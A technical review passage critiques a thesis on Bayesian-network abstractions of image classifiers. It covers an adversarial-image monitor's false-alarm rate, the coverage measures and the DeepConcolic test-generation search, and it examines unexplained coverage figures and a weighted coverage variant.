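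A monitor needs a very low rate of false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of altered images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one image in 1,000 has been altered, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

so more than 98% of the alarms would be false. The attacker could also adapt by choosing changes that keep the features in common combinations of intervals.

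The monitor withholds a label when the surrogate and the original network disagree, but the accuracies that Alshareef reports don't show whether this would work. On CIFAR-10, these accuracies imply that the two disagree on at least 19% of images altered with PGD, which is close to the minimum of 18% for clean images.

### Measuring coverage and searching for new tests

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. Berthier and colleagues define a similar measure for hidden features. They keep the graph and the intervals, fill the tables from the test images, and calculate for each feature the share of its intervals with a probability of at least some tiny threshold $\varepsilon$. With $F$ features, the coverage is

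$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f} \frac{\text{number of intervals of } f \text{ with probability} \geq \varepsilon}{\text{number of intervals of } f}$$

A related measure does the same for the entries of the conditional probability tables. Suppose there are four tables with eight entries each, and two of them each have one entry below the threshold. The coverage is then $\frac14(1 + 1 + \frac78 + \frac78) = \frac{15}{16}$, or about 94%.

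DeepConcolic can try to raise the coverage by creating new images. Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Choose an interval that the test images rarely or never reach.
2. Find the test image whose feature value is closest to that interval.
3. Solve a linear program for the smallest change, in the $L_\infty$ norm, that should move the feature into the interval.
4. Run the new image through the original network, and keep it if it is close enough to the old one.
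5. If the label has changed, record the new image as adversarial.

The linear program only approximates the network's layers, so the new image often misses its target. The software can keep these images because they may be better starting points for later rounds.

In the 2021 experiments on small MNIST networks, Berthier and colleagues ran 360 searches of up to 100 rounds for each measure. Between 10% and 60% of the rounds produced a new test image. Coverage rose in jumps separated by long plateaus, and producing more images didn't reliably raise it. The searches found adversarial images, most of them in the first 30 to 40 rounds.

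In one set of 32 Fashion-MNIST searches reported in the thesis, each starting from ten images, coverage rose in only eight. The searches produced 1,041 new images, of which 22 were adversarial, and most searches took about 25 minutes. Against the same network, one step of FGSM per image caused over 4,000 new mistakes on 10,000 images. The comparison is rough, because the search may have allowed only smaller changes, but an attack is clearly the quicker way to find adversarial images. Coverage was also a poor guide to finding them, since the search that found the most, nine, didn't raise its coverage at all.

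### Coverage that no image explains

Some of the coverage figures in the thesis can't be counts of the intervals that test images reached. One search used nine features with seven intervals each, two of them outer, and started with ten ordinary test images and a coverage of 0.8095, which is 51 of the 63 intervals. None of the 20,000 training images used to set the intervals had reached any of the 18 outer ones. Even if the ten test images reached all 45 other intervals, they would also have had to reach six outer ones, which is practically impossible.

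The likely cause is that the software takes each interval's probability from the Bayesian network instead of counting images. Because its independence assumptions are false, the network assigns some probability to combinations of parent intervals that never occur. If the software fills the empty rows for those combinations with equal probabilities, every interval of the next feature gets a small positive probability. Alshareef set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$, so even a tiny probability counts as coverage.

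If this happens for all the features in the second and third layers, and the test images reach every ordinary interval in the first layer, the coverage is

$$\frac13\left(\frac57 + 1 + 1\right) \approx 0.9048$$

Seven of the eight searches with five ordinary intervals and 100 starting images ended at exactly this value. Some other searches reportedly reached new intervals in later layers, so the explanation may not fit every case. Anyone using the measure should count the test images in each interval directly, which is also simpler.

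### Weighted coverage

Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2023) proposed using the feature weights in testing, so that important features count for more. The weighted measure replaces $1/F$ in the coverage formula with each feature's weight, and the search first targets intervals of the features with the largest weights. In the thesis, Alshareef reports that this achieves higher coverage and argues that it makes test results more trustworthy.

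In one pair of searches, the ordinary search raised ordinary coverage from 0.8095 to 0.8413, reaching two new intervals and finding one adversarial image. The weighted search raised weighted coverage from 0.8409 to 0.8957, reaching three new intervals and finding three adversarial images. The two coverage scores are on different scales. A new interval adds $1/63 \approx 0.016$ to ordinary coverage, but for a feature with weight 0.166 it adds $0.166/7 \approx 0.024$ to weighted coverage. A search that targets the heaviest features first will therefore tend to gain more on the weighted scale, even if it reaches no more intervals.

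Alshareef notes that 254 of 256 unweighted searches failed to reach full coverage, and worries that the missing intervals could be vital to the network. Many of them are probably outer intervals, which the training data never reached and realistic images may never reach either.

Coverage of single neurons has the opposite problem. Huang, Sun and colleagues report in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* that a small number of test inputs can reach full coverage under some of these older measures, and that adding more inputs doesn't consistently improve the models. Both kinds of measure should be judged by whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more mistakes.

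One could check this by drawing many test sets of the same size, measuring the coverage of each, and counting the distinct kinds of mistake the classifier makes on it. The weighted and unweighted searches should start from the same images, run for the same time, and be scored by the same count. The comparison should include random changes and an ordinary attack such as PGD as baselines, since neither needs a Bayesian network or feature weights.
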